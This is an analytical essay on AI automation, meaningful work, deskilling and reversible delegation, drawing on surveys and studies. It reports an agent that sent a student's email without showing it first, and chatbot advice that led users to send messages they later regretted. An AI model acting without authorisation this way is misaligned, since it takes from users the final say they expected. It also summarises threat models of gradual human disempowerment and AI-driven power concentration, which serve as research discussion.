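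Under the proposal, somebody would have to decide what the rules should prevent and which difficulties people are better off facing themselves. Yudkowsky does not care whether he or an AI cures cancer, so long as somebody does, and few parents would want their child to break a leg so that others could learn to climb more carefully. Danaher goes further and argues that people may have a duty to leave important tasks to machines that do them better, as they might have to give up driving if self-driving cars were safer.

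Good rules could also give people control without making them needed. If the superintelligence could repair Owen's roof in a second but left the job to him, his work would keep the rain out. But he would know that his work was necessary only because the superintelligence had held back, and he might reasonably feel that he was playing a game he had never agreed to play.

### Losing a particular job

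Even if a future society offered many other sources of meaning, they might not make up for what people lost during the transition. The economist Daniel Susskind argues that work matters so much to people largely because they spend so much time on it, and that they could find meaning elsewhere. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, accepts that they could in principle but argues that the loss would remain.

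Scripter argues that in a society that respects people for having jobs, losing one can make a person feel like a failure, however many hobbies are available. Scripter also argues that people build their identities and projects over many years. A lorry driver who has made life on the road part of who he is cannot transfer that attachment to volunteering just because volunteering is worthwhile. Similarly, Owen might agree that singing in a choir is a fine way to spend an evening but not find that it replaces twelve years of getting the buses right.

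People sometimes rebuild their lives after losing a career, as they do after a divorce. Scripter accepts this but points out that it can take a long time and that some people never manage it. The argument also covers only a transitional period in which many people still work. Later generations might have no careers to grieve for, but their lack of grief would not settle whether they had lost anything, since people can adapt their wishes to the options they have.

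### People who live without a job

Many people already live without paid work. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of several such groups, and also of lottery winners who could afford to stop working and citizens of Gulf states with secure government jobs. It concludes that people can do well without ordinary employment, but that it matters greatly whether they chose to leave it.

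The evidence on unemployment is the bleakest. In a Danish study of workers who lost their jobs when plants closed, mortality was 79 per cent higher in the year of the job loss and still 11 per cent higher twenty years later, despite Denmark's generous welfare system. Because a closure puts a whole workplace out of work at once, poor health is less likely to explain who became unemployed. Day to day, unemployed people may feel about as good as people with jobs, since they have more time for leisure, but they are less satisfied with their lives.

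Retirees have also stopped working, but more than 90 per cent of them in large American surveys are satisfied with their lives. One study found that the wellbeing of about 70 per cent of retirees changed little, while about 25 per cent got worse and then recovered, and about 5 per cent improved. It found no group that declined permanently, though it included only people who lived for about eight years or more after retiring.

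Between 20 and 30 per cent of retirees feel that they had no choice about retiring, for example because they were ill or lost their jobs. They report worse physical and mental wellbeing than people who chose to retire, even when researchers adjust for health and income. In a study of mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst adjusted, worse even than those who worked because they needed the money but would rather have been at home.

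These comparisons fit the view that people need to be able to go along willingly with how their lives are run. They do not prove that choice itself makes the difference, because people were not randomly assigned to have a choice. Someone who retires willingly may have an interesting hobby or a happy marriage to retire to, and might have done well anyway. Studies that compare countries with different retirement rules also find that early retirement lowers cognitive ability, so even someone who retires willingly and is content may be losing some of that ability without noticing.

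Other people's expectations matter too. In Germany, unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age and counted as retired, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found a 23 per cent fall in depression when people passed the early retirement age. British research found that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner or many people in the same region are also unemployed. These findings support Scripter's claim that the meaning of losing a job depends on the surrounding society, and suggest the harm could shrink if nearly everyone stopped working.

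Depending on somebody else's money can be risky even for people who are content, because they may have little control over whether it continues. In 2001, most Gulf states employed more than 60 per cent of their working citizens in the public sector, where jobs tended to be well paid and undemanding. Public employees across Arab countries reported being happier than private-sector employees. But after oil prices crashed in the 2010s, some governments cut subsidies and often responded to protests with repression. Women who divorce after 50, many of whom gave up paid work to raise children, see their standard of living fall by 45 per cent on average, compared with 21 per cent for men.

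### Whether people would give up their jobs

Studies of lottery winners suggest that people want to work even when they don't need the money. Chan and colleagues report that 85 to 89 per cent of winners in American and Swedish studies kept working. The average prize was just under $400,000 in the Swedish study and $7.2 million in one of the American ones. Many of the Swedish winners used the money to take unpaid leave or work shorter hours.

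A recent survey seems to show nearly the opposite. Julian Jacobs's *What is Work For?*, published in October 2026, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Although 81 per cent were satisfied with their jobs, most workers said they would leave if guaranteed an income equal to their current salary. One fifth said they would stay even if guaranteed 120 per cent of it.

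The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a lottery winner can keep both the prize and the job, while the workers in the survey would have to leave their jobs to get the income. Someone who earned €40,000 and turned down €48,000 would be giving up €8,000 a year, and all the extra free time, to work. Strikingly, one worker in five said they would do this, though the offer was imaginary and people might answer differently if it were real.

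The share who would stay was similar for people on low, middle and high incomes, at 21, 18 and 22 per cent. It was 17 per cent among manual workers and 21 per cent among office workers, so attachment to work is not confined to people with glamorous jobs. Nearly a quarter of those who valued their work for its own sake would refuse the highest offer. But the typical person in that group would leave for 80 per cent of their salary, compared with 70 per cent for those who worked mainly for the money. Many people who find their work meaningful would apparently accept a lower income to stop doing it.

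Google DeepMind, which develops advanced AI, was involved in both works. Chan and the other three reviewers work there. Jacobs works there and at Oxford, and the company supported the survey. A company that could automate people's jobs has an interest in how the public sees that prospect. But the conclusions don't especially suit the company, since both works warn that a guaranteed income might not replace what people get from their jobs.

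### A society in which nobody is needed

None of these groups provides a fair test of deep redundancy. The unemployed live among people who have jobs and may look down on them, so they could do worse than people in a society where nobody worked. Retirees can look back on decades of useful work, and lottery winners can keep jobs in which other people depend on them. Gulf citizens had jobs to go to, while migrants did much of the private-sector work. Stay-at-home parents have children who need them throughout the day.

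Choosing to stop work would also be different if nobody needed the work. Owen might be able to choose when to stop planning buses, but he could not make the town depend on him again. The existing studies compare people who wanted to leave a job with people who did not, and somebody could still use the help of people in both groups.

Chan and colleagues suggest that volunteering could replace some of the benefits of work, because studies have found that older people benefit from as little as an hour of volunteering a week. Volunteers benefit more when they feel appreciated. But a woman who visits a lonely hospital patient today may be his only visitor, and the studies cannot show how she would feel if he preferred the company of a machine.

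## How reasonable delegation can add up to a lasting loss of control

A society in which nobody is needed could come about without anyone choosing it. People might hand over one task at a time, each for a good reason and on terms that let them take it back, and still end up unable to take most of them back.

Suppose four people plan bus services for a council. When one of them retires, the council gives her work to an AI agent. This is sensible because the agent is good and costs less. It is also easy to undo, because the other three could train a successor. The council does the same when each of the others retires. The fourth decision saves about as much money as the first, but it leaves nobody who could train a successor.

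Meanwhile, neighbouring towns have bought agents too, so there are no planners to hire from elsewhere. The hospital now changes its shifts every week, because the agent can rearrange the buses overnight. No human planner could write a new timetable every week, so ending the contract would leave nurses stranded. The council has therefore lost most of its effective control, even though it still has the right to end the contract.

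The British monarch is in a similar position. A bill becomes law only with royal assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708, and one who tried today would probably not keep the power for long.

The argument has three premises: people lose skills they stop using, competition puts anyone who goes back to working without automation at a disadvantage, and institutions reorganise around the machine. The first is the best measured.

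### Whether people lose the skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

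AI may not have caused the drop. The clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more people from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, thinks the heavier workload could be responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The doctors also found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients on days when they used AI, which is still below the original 28.4 per cent. If AI helps at all, something else, such as a change in the patients, may have lowered the rate both with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI partly makes up for a loss that it causes.

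A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI in colonoscopy. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 31.9 per cent of patients before, 39.5 per cent with AI and 36.3 per cent afterwards. For the experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, neither group was reliably better or worse at the end than at the start.

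This is only moderately reassuring. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase, and beginners improve with practice, which could hide a loss of skill. The experienced doctors got no measurable help from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues think the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. Budzyń and colleagues suspect their doctors had become less motivated and focused when working without AI. That would be more a change of habit than a loss of ability, and people can presumably recover from it faster. It would also mean that practice alone is not enough to prevent it, because the Polish doctors had kept working without AI in almost half of their colonoscopies.

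*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

### Skills that people never learn

Owen could probably plan buses again after a few years away, but a young colleague who had only ever watched the agent do it would have to learn from the beginning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this kind of loss by asking 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code). A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's *AI assistance coding skills*, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The assistant also did not make people reliably faster.

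Programmers who left all the coding to the assistant finished soonest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 per cent. Those who had it write the code and then worked to understand the result took 24 minutes and scored 86 per cent. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and the 26 of them were spread over six ways of working, so each figure comes from only a few people.

The assistant in this experiment ran on GPT-4o, an old model by 2026. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports the same pattern of higher productivity and poorer understanding among students who built games with coding agents that worked more independently.

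When Italy briefly banned ChatGPT in 2023, it accidentally tested what happens when people take work back from an automated system. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, describes a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky of 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub. During the ban, less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code, and experienced ones were only slightly slower at routine tasks. But ChatGPT was about four months old, so hardly anyone could have forgotten how to program, and no company had yet built its staffing around the tool.

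A shortage of skilled staff may matter more than existing staff forgetting their skills. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) warns that AI is taking over the simple work from which junior programmers used to learn, and that companies that hire fewer juniors now will have fewer senior programmers later. Companies would not expect a junior whose training suffers in 2025 to do senior work until 2030 to 2035. If the forecast is right, they will discover the shortage years after causing it, much as the council did with its planners.

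### The cost of going back alone

Competition can keep people from taking work back even if they have lost no skill. Suppose two accountants compete for the same clients and each earns €60,000 a year. If only one delegates work to an AI agent, that accountant takes on more clients and earns €70,000, while the other earns €40,000. If both delegate, they have to cut their fees, and each earns €55,000.

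Mara does better by delegating whatever Lewis does:

70,000 > 60,000 if Lewis does his own work;

55,000 > 40,000 if Lewis delegates.

Lewis is in the same position, so both delegate, and each ends up €5,000 worse off than if neither had. Mara can dismiss her agent whenever she likes, but doing so alone would cost her

55,000 − 40,000 = €15,000 a year.

The figures are invented, and the clients, who now pay less, may gain more than the accountants lose. Mara has still lost a choice that nobody formally took from her. She and Lewis could agree to go back together, but such an agreement would be harder to reach among two hundred thousand accountants.

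### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of argument to whole societies in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through a long series of small improvements in AI, without any machine seizing power.

People have influence in the economy partly because employers need their work. If AI does the work better, people lose their wages and their part in deciding what companies do. In culture, AI could come to produce most of what people read and watch. Until now, a culture that made its members unable to work or look after themselves tended to die out, but that check would weaken if machines did the work. Governments have had reason to keep citizens reasonably content because they depend on citizens' labour and taxes. A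 government that lived off taxes on machines would have less reason to do so, just as some Gulf states could cut subsidies when oil prices fell. Politicians might also rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass and then to write those laws.

Each loss could make the others worse. People without economic power would find it harder to get laws passed that protect their income, and if AI made most of their culture, they might come to believe that handing over more control was a good idea.

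*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a detailed reply on the Alignment Forum, disputes almost every step of this argument. It argues that if machines do all the work, the income goes to their owners, who are people, and that people with money also decide which films and books sell. It is especially skeptical that the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies could lose control by accident. If their AI reliably did what they wanted, they could ask it whether they were about to lose power, and they would have every reason to cooperate to prevent it. The reply therefore predicts that AI that works as intended will concentrate power in a few people. Its rough guess is that this outcome, or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims, is about ten times likelier than everyone losing power to AI that works as intended.

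This is a strong objection to the claim about humanity as a whole, but it doesn't help Ruth or Owen. They would still have lost control, to a small number of powerful people instead of to nobody in particular, and neither could get it back.

The reply also argues that handing decisions to well-designed AI could increase people's effective control, because AI would be better at getting them what they want. That could be true, as when a surgical robot gives a surgeon finer control. But it would stop being true if people could no longer change the AI's goals, however well it served them.

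One of Kulveit's co-authors defends the argument in the discussion of the LessWrong post *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*. The co-author argues that even if everybody had a perfectly loyal AI representative, the representatives might be unable to solve problems that require everyone to act together. If rival towns in an arms race each sent a brilliant AI diplomat, the co-author is not certain whether the diplomats would find a settlement or only cleverer threats. Mara and Lewis's situation gives the worry some support, since a loyal adviser would correctly tell each of them to delegate.

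In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that people will notice what is happening and fight it. The gradual scenarios describe one loss leading to another, but leave out this resistance. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people can decline to walk through. History supports this objection. Even the British monarchy resisted losing its powers, and Charles I was beheaded after fighting a civil war over them.

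But resistance works best while other people still need those who resist. If Owen and his three colleagues had gone on strike before the council bought the agent, the town would soon have had to negotiate, whereas it might not notice a strike afterwards. The Alignment Forum reply recommends dealing with problems as they emerge, since a gradual process gives people time to understand it. That is good advice only if people can still act on what they learn.

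### What people hand over to a chatbot

Most evidence about these large-scale effects is indirect, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied what individuals hand over in practice. They used an AI model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time, and two of Kulveit's co-authors also worked on the study.

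The study considers people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A conversation rarely reveals a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, some people repeatedly asked Claude what to say to someone they were dating. Claude gave them the exact words and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying, and they appeared to send the messages as written.

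Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's beliefs, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the researchers found signs that people had actually adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018 per cent they found signs that people had acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true figures are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to report regrets.

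In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when people had visibly acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. Users can take harm into account in their ratings only if they have noticed it. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings could also reflect a lasting wish to defer to somebody.

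The study assessed each conversation separately, and its definition concerns what happens to people rather than what they can do, so it does not test whether people lose the ability to manage without AI. It is mainly relevant to the argument's starting premise, that each act of delegation is sensible. Asking AI to write one difficult message may be sensible, but someone who asks it to write every message may be just as satisfied each time, and so have no obvious reason to stop.

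### Calculators and lifts

People have lost many skills to machines without much harm. A shopkeeper who has forgotten long division depends on her calculator, but this gives its maker little power over her. She can buy another for a few euros, she will probably notice if it shows a total of €4,000 for six loaves, and it doesn't influence what she sells.

Sharma and colleagues say that people who lose the ability to navigate by the stars but gain satellite navigation are not disempowered, because they can still see the world accurately and act on their values. That seems right for a family driving to the coast. But an enemy could interfere with the satellites a navy relies on, and in 2015 the US Naval Academy went back to teaching celestial navigation. The navy only needed enough officers to learn it, not every sailor.

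Lifts are a better test, because whole cities now depend on them. Architects build towers that nobody would live in without lifts, and a woman on the thirtieth floor who cannot manage the stairs cannot do without one. Yet people have lost little control through this dependence. A lift goes to the floor they choose, everybody knows at once when it has broken down, and many companies can repair it.

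Losing a skill to a machine does the most damage when people need that skill to judge the machine. An AI agent that pays Ruth's electricity bill is much like a lift. An agent that chooses which job applicants a manager sees is different, because it makes part of the hiring decision itself and the manager never meets the people it wrongly rejected. If she has also forgotten how to read an application, she can't easily tell whether she should replace the agent.

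### What would make a delegation reversible

A delegation is safely reversible if people could take the task back before being without it did serious harm. That gives a simple test:

time needed to take the task back ≤ time people can manage without the machine.

Ruth can book her own flight in an hour and usually has weeks to do it. Suppose that the council needs two years to train a planner, and that its last timetable would remain usable for six months if the agent failed. The council would then have neither a usable timetable nor a trained planner for eighteen months, even though its contract lets it cancel at any time. An undo button wouldn't help, because it only reverses changes to the timetable and the council would need someone who can plan a new one.

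Delegation passes the test only if somebody retains the skill. That need not be the person who delegated, so Ruth can forget how to do her taxes as long as there are accountants. But somebody has to keep doing real work, and the Polish study suggests that even regular practice may not be enough if people come to expect the machine's help. The council might keep one planner who writes the Sunday timetable without the agent and is responsible for the result.

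A skilled planner also needs a working alternative to the agent. Owen could do little without the passenger counts, the route records and a timetable simple enough for a person to change. A second company's agent would protect the council if the first company raised its prices, but not if both agents made the same mistake. If the hospital keeps changing its shifts every week, no human planner will be able to replace the agent, however good the records are.

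Finally, people need a real chance to leave. Mara has the skill and her clients' files, but leaving would cost her €15,000 a year. Ruth could be in a similar position if an employer or insurer insisted that she use the agent. People often can't solve this problem on their own. If a professional rule required every accountant to do one set of accounts in ten by hand, Mara could keep up her skill without losing clients to Lewis, though the clients would pay somewhat more.

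These conditions are easy to overestimate on paper, so the council would do better to run the buses without the agent for a week each year. The council would learn whether the planner still knew the job, whether the records were complete and how badly the hospital coped. The exercise would cost money and make some people late for work. That would be excessive for a spelling checker, but not for a system that a whole town needs to get to work.

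## Which parts of a task people want to keep

A council has to keep somebody who can plan buses, even if nobody enjoys it. Ruth has more freedom to choose which parts of her own affairs she keeps, and she can hand over just part of a task. Suppose she is organising a birthday party for her father. She might want to do some of the work herself, such as writing the invitations. She might want company, and so talk through the guest list with the agent. She might want to lead by deciding what they settle next. Or she might want only final approval, so that no invitation goes out until she agrees to it.

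A person can keep one of these without the others. A minister who signs a letter that civil servants wrote has the final word but does none of the writing, while a singer in Ruth's choir does the singing and lets the conductor lead.

### A survey across nine areas of life

For the study *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Sarah Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026, all of whom had used AI before. They wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and showed each person one from every area. For each scenario, people said how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

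Only 15.0 per cent of the answers were "the entire amount", and 16.0 per cent were "none". The rest were "a little" (17.7 per cent), "a moderate amount" (25.6 per cent) or "a lot" (25.8 per cent). On a scale from 0 to 4, people were most willing to delegate travel (an average of 2.40) and communication (2.37), and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support (1.51).

The averages don't show how divided people were about personal finance. It had the second-highest share of people who wanted AI to do nothing (18.7 per cent) and the third-highest share who wanted it to do everything (17.0 per cent). Some of this division may come from differences between the tasks, since cancelling an unused subscription is less alarming than connecting every bank account to an agent.

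Wheeler and colleagues also estimated how people's other answers were related to the amount of automation they wanted, holding the rest constant. Each extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, went with 0.473 points more automation. Each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling went with 0.077 points less. For two people at opposite ends of each scale, four points apart, the differences would be

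trust: 4 × 0.473 = 1.89 points more automation;

worry: 4 × 0.077 = 0.31 points less automation.

People therefore seem to hold on to tasks mainly because they doubt the agent, and much less because they would miss the work. If so, they may want to keep less as agents improve. But the figure of 0.077 is an average over all nine areas, including tasks few people would miss, such as tracking lost luggage or sorting receipts. The researchers did not test whether the link was stronger in some areas, such as creative work.

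Meaning appears to matter more in a study of people's own jobs. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) had 202 American workers rate how pointless their tasks felt, using statements such as "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change". When a task scored one standard deviation higher for pointlessness, workers' wish to have AI do it was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. A single job can contain both meaningful and less meaningful tasks. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but recording vital signs less meaningful.

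The two results are not directly comparable, because Ghia and colleagues did not adjust for trust. People may trust AI least with the work they care about most. If so, an analysis that holds trust constant would understate the effect of caring about the work.

### Whether people want the final word

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a person keeps authority over the decisions that matter. Their main evidence comes from an open-ended question about how people would like the AI to perform the task. People wanted the AI to help or work alongside them in 66.2 per cent of the 2,156 usable answers, to do the task itself in 48.0 per cent, and to do both in 25.6 per cent. One person wanted it to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes".

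People explicitly asked to review, approve or override what the AI did, or to have the final say, in only 8.8 per cent of the answers. The conclusion therefore relies heavily on people who asked for "help", which is an ambiguous word. Somebody who asks a travel agent to help her find a hotel may be happy if the agent simply books one. Also, a single researcher sorted all the answers, discussing the unclear ones with colleagues, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed.

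But probably more than 8.8 per cent of people want the final word. The question was about the AI's part in the task, so people who wanted the final word may not have thought to say so. The survey had no question about who should have the final say. It did ask how far people would want AI to lead when working with a human, and the average was 2.65 out of 5, between "a little" and "a moderate amount".

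The sample may also have been unusually willing to delegate, since 61.9 per cent had a positive view of AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that Wheeler and colleagues cite, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. A majority wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives.

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, for five tasks with made-up documents and a test email account. After each task, they rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 out of 5 for an email to a professor, which the agent wrote and sent without showing it to them first. The averages for the other four tasks were between 2.40 and 2.85. Those tasks were finding a payment deadline, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking which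 file to submit for a course.

The submission check had the lowest average, although the researchers designed it to have the highest stakes. A student could still look at the file before submitting it, whereas nobody could take back the email. People may therefore care less about approving important work than about approving actions that reach somebody else and cannot be undone. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two features, because the email had both.

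The researchers use "delegation regret" to mean regretting that an agent acted without authorisation, even though it did the job well. One student admitted telling the agent to send an email but still thought it should have stopped for a review. The student evidently did not mean the instruction as permission to send whatever the agent wrote.

The students also rated the email the least successful of the five results, at 3.70 out of 5, so some of their regret may have been about the email itself. They all did the tasks in the same order, and they might have reacted less strongly if the agent had shown them a draft. Even so, the contrast with the 8.8 per cent is striking, and people may not think to ask for the final say until a message has gone out in their name.

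### Household robots and the people behind them

How much agency people feel can depend more on who else is involved than on how much a machine does by itself. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, described four household robots to 21 people aged 18 to 34. The user steered the first robot by remote control and taught the second by demonstration. A professional operator steered the third from elsewhere. The fourth acted autonomously on its manufacturer's program, and the researchers counted the manufacturer as a third party. Participants rated how much agency they would feel with each robot, from 1 to 5.

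The researchers' model starts at 3.37 for the robot that the user steers. It subtracts 0.87 if the robot acts autonomously and 2.00 if a third party is involved, and adds back 0.98 if both are true:

| Robot | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user steers it | 3.37 |
| The user teaches it | 3.37 − 0.87 = 2.50 |
| A professional steers it | 3.37 − 2.00 = 1.37 |
| It follows the manufacturer's program | 3.37 − 0.87 − 2.00 + 0.98 = 1.48 |

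Involving a third party reduced people's sense of agency more than the robot's autonomy did. This fits the experiments in which people paid more to avoid having a stranger choose for them than to avoid having a coin flip decide. People who said they trusted the third party gave ratings about 1.25 points higher, which would raise the professional's robot to the same rating as the one they had taught.

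However, the robot that learned from its user was also described as letting the user take over with a controller at any time, so people may have valued the override as much as the teaching. The study was very small, and none of the participants used a robot. Yang and colleagues measured how much agency people imagined they would feel, which may not match their effective control.

People's choice of robot depended on the task. Most were happy for an autonomous robot, or one they had taught, to water the plants. They overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves when it was preparing a snack for a child with allergies. Steering it themselves was also the most popular choice when it was playing a board game with their sick mother, but some people's second choice was to have a professional steer it. One person thought that having a human in control would do more to keep the mother from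 feeling lonely. In that case people wanted to keep human company in the task, for the mother's sake as well as their own.

### The Human Agency Scale

A much larger study of paid work, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations and had 52 AI experts judge the same tasks. To compare the answers, the researchers created the Human Agency Scale, which describes how much a person has to contribute, whereas the older ten-level scale describes how much a computer does.

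| Level | The researchers' definition | The answer workers could choose |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The agent does the whole task alone | No collaboration needed |
| H2 | The agent needs a little human input to do its best | Limited collaboration needed |
| H3 | Person and agent are equal partners and do better together than apart | Moderate collaboration needed |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to complete the task | Considerable collaboration needed |
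| H5 | The agent cannot work without continuous human involvement | Essential collaboration needed |

H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts considered necessary on 47.5 per cent of the tasks, the same level on 26.9 per cent, and a lower level on about a quarter.

Shao and colleagues interpret the answers as how much involvement workers want, but the question was how much collaboration would be *needed* to do the task effectively. A worker who thinks AI makes a lot of mistakes would choose a high level even if she would love to be rid of the task. Among workers who expressed concerns about using AI at work, 45 per cent doubted its accuracy or reliability, while only 16.3 per cent mentioned its lack of human qualities, a category that included wanting to keep creative control and make their own decisions.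 H3 is also the middle of the scale, so people who chose "moderate collaboration" may not have had an equal partnership in mind.

Workers' answers to a separate question, about what they wanted, are better evidence. They rated how much they would want an AI to do each task for them if it could do it completely. The average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1 per cent of tasks. Among workers open to automation, the most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed, though the correlation was modest (−0.28). In arts, design and media, the average was above the midpoint for only 17.1 per cent of tasks. One worker in this field wanted AI to remove the tedious parts of the workflow but added, "No content creation".

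The experts' ratings date from early 2025, and some now look wrong. For example, mathematician was one of only two occupations they rated mostly H5. Repeating the survey could help to show what the workers were rating. Their answers should have fallen as AI improved if they were describing what AI needs from them, but changed much less if they were describing what they want to keep.

People who want to work with AI may also want it to behave differently from the AI they are given. Ranjit and colleagues found that workers preferred AI that was straightforward, tolerant and practical, while developers put more emphasis on making it polite, strict and imaginative.

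### Public opinion about who should decide

All the studies so far in this section surveyed people in the United States. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) uses survey answers collected in 2023 from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries. On average, 75.7 per cent would accept an AI companion, 60.6 per cent an AI mental-health adviser, 49.8 per cent an AI teacher for their child, and 45.3 per cent a diagnosis from an AI doctor.

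The international survey's figure for mental health doesn't necessarily contradict the American survey, in which people were least willing to delegate it. The international survey asked only whether people would talk through a "minor mental health challenge" with a chatbot, and someone who does that still makes all her own decisions. In the American survey, too, 68 per cent of the answers about mental health were in favour of AI doing at least a little. The international survey's statement about a "companion" also described a modest role, to "support me in day-to-day tasks", which sounds more like Ruth's agent than like a friend.

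The share who would accept the mental-health adviser ranged from 33.0 to 85.9 per cent across countries, so the American results may be a poor guide to what people want elsewhere.

Other surveys ask people to choose between a human and an algorithm. For *On Preferring People to Algorithms* (2025), Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch asked representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, most of them involving serious risks. A strong majority in every country preferred a human to decide. A brief description of the data behind the algorithm reduced that majority by 11 percentage points, while a brief description of the human's expertise increased it by only 3. An earlier study by Sunstein and Reisch, *Do people like algorithms?*, found people about equally divided when they knew nothing about the human or the algorithm. These opinions are probably not very settled, since they vary this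 much with the questions and a few sentences of information.

These surveys are also weak evidence of whether people want personal control. A patient may want a doctor rather than an algorithm to choose her treatment without wanting to choose it herself. She might prefer the doctor because she could argue with him, which would give her some influence, or because she thinks he knows more.

### Stated preferences and behaviour

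People who answer a survey face no consequences for their answers. When Wheeler and colleagues asked people what one-time price they would pay to have a task automated, the median was $10, but one answer was $200,000. The experiments on the control premium are more convincing in this respect because participants gave up real money, but those experiments covered a much narrower range of decisions.

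Even a real choice may not predict what people will like. Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* describes an experiment in which 64 per cent of participants preferred to have an algorithm, rather than a person, decide how much they earned. But participants were generally happier with the decisions that people made.

People's choices also depend on what they are offered first. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* reports that, in an online survey of about 4,000 people, respondents preferred to have a person involved as the stakes rose but tended to stay with the option they were given first. If Ruth does the same, her agent's settings will reflect its maker's choices more than her own. She might also ask to approve every email and then stop reading them after a week. The students who wanted to approve their email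 had sent only one, so their answers don't show whether they would keep reading.

Use is also an imperfect measure of preference. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 per cent of use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude around the end of 2024. Those workers may have been few, or unable to find a tool that did what they wanted.

At work, someone else often decides which parts of a task a person keeps. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) notes that studies of preferences mostly ask what workers want AI to do, but workers who already have AI must work within the lines of authority that come with it. Owen might want to lead the planning and let the agent work out the departure times, but the council could let the agent lead and leave Owen with the final word and the blame when a bus doesn't come.

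## When a system should act, ask or wait

Suppose Ruth likes to decide for herself how she spends her weekends, and her agent knows this. Her choir emails to say that a place has come free on its weekend trip. The agent could book the place, ask her whether she wants it, or leave the email for her to read. If it booked everything she might like, she would sometimes lose a deposit. Asking her about everything would save her little or no effort compared with reading her own email.

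Researchers have proposed two formal rules for how much a helpful system should do without being asked. Under the first, the system compares the expected values of acting, asking and waiting, which requires guessing what the person wants. Under the second, the system avoids that guess by keeping as many outcomes as possible available to the person.

### What acting, asking and waiting are worth

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) worked out the expected-value rule for LookOut, a program that ran inside Microsoft's email software. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If it couldn't identify the day, it showed a whole week instead of guessing.

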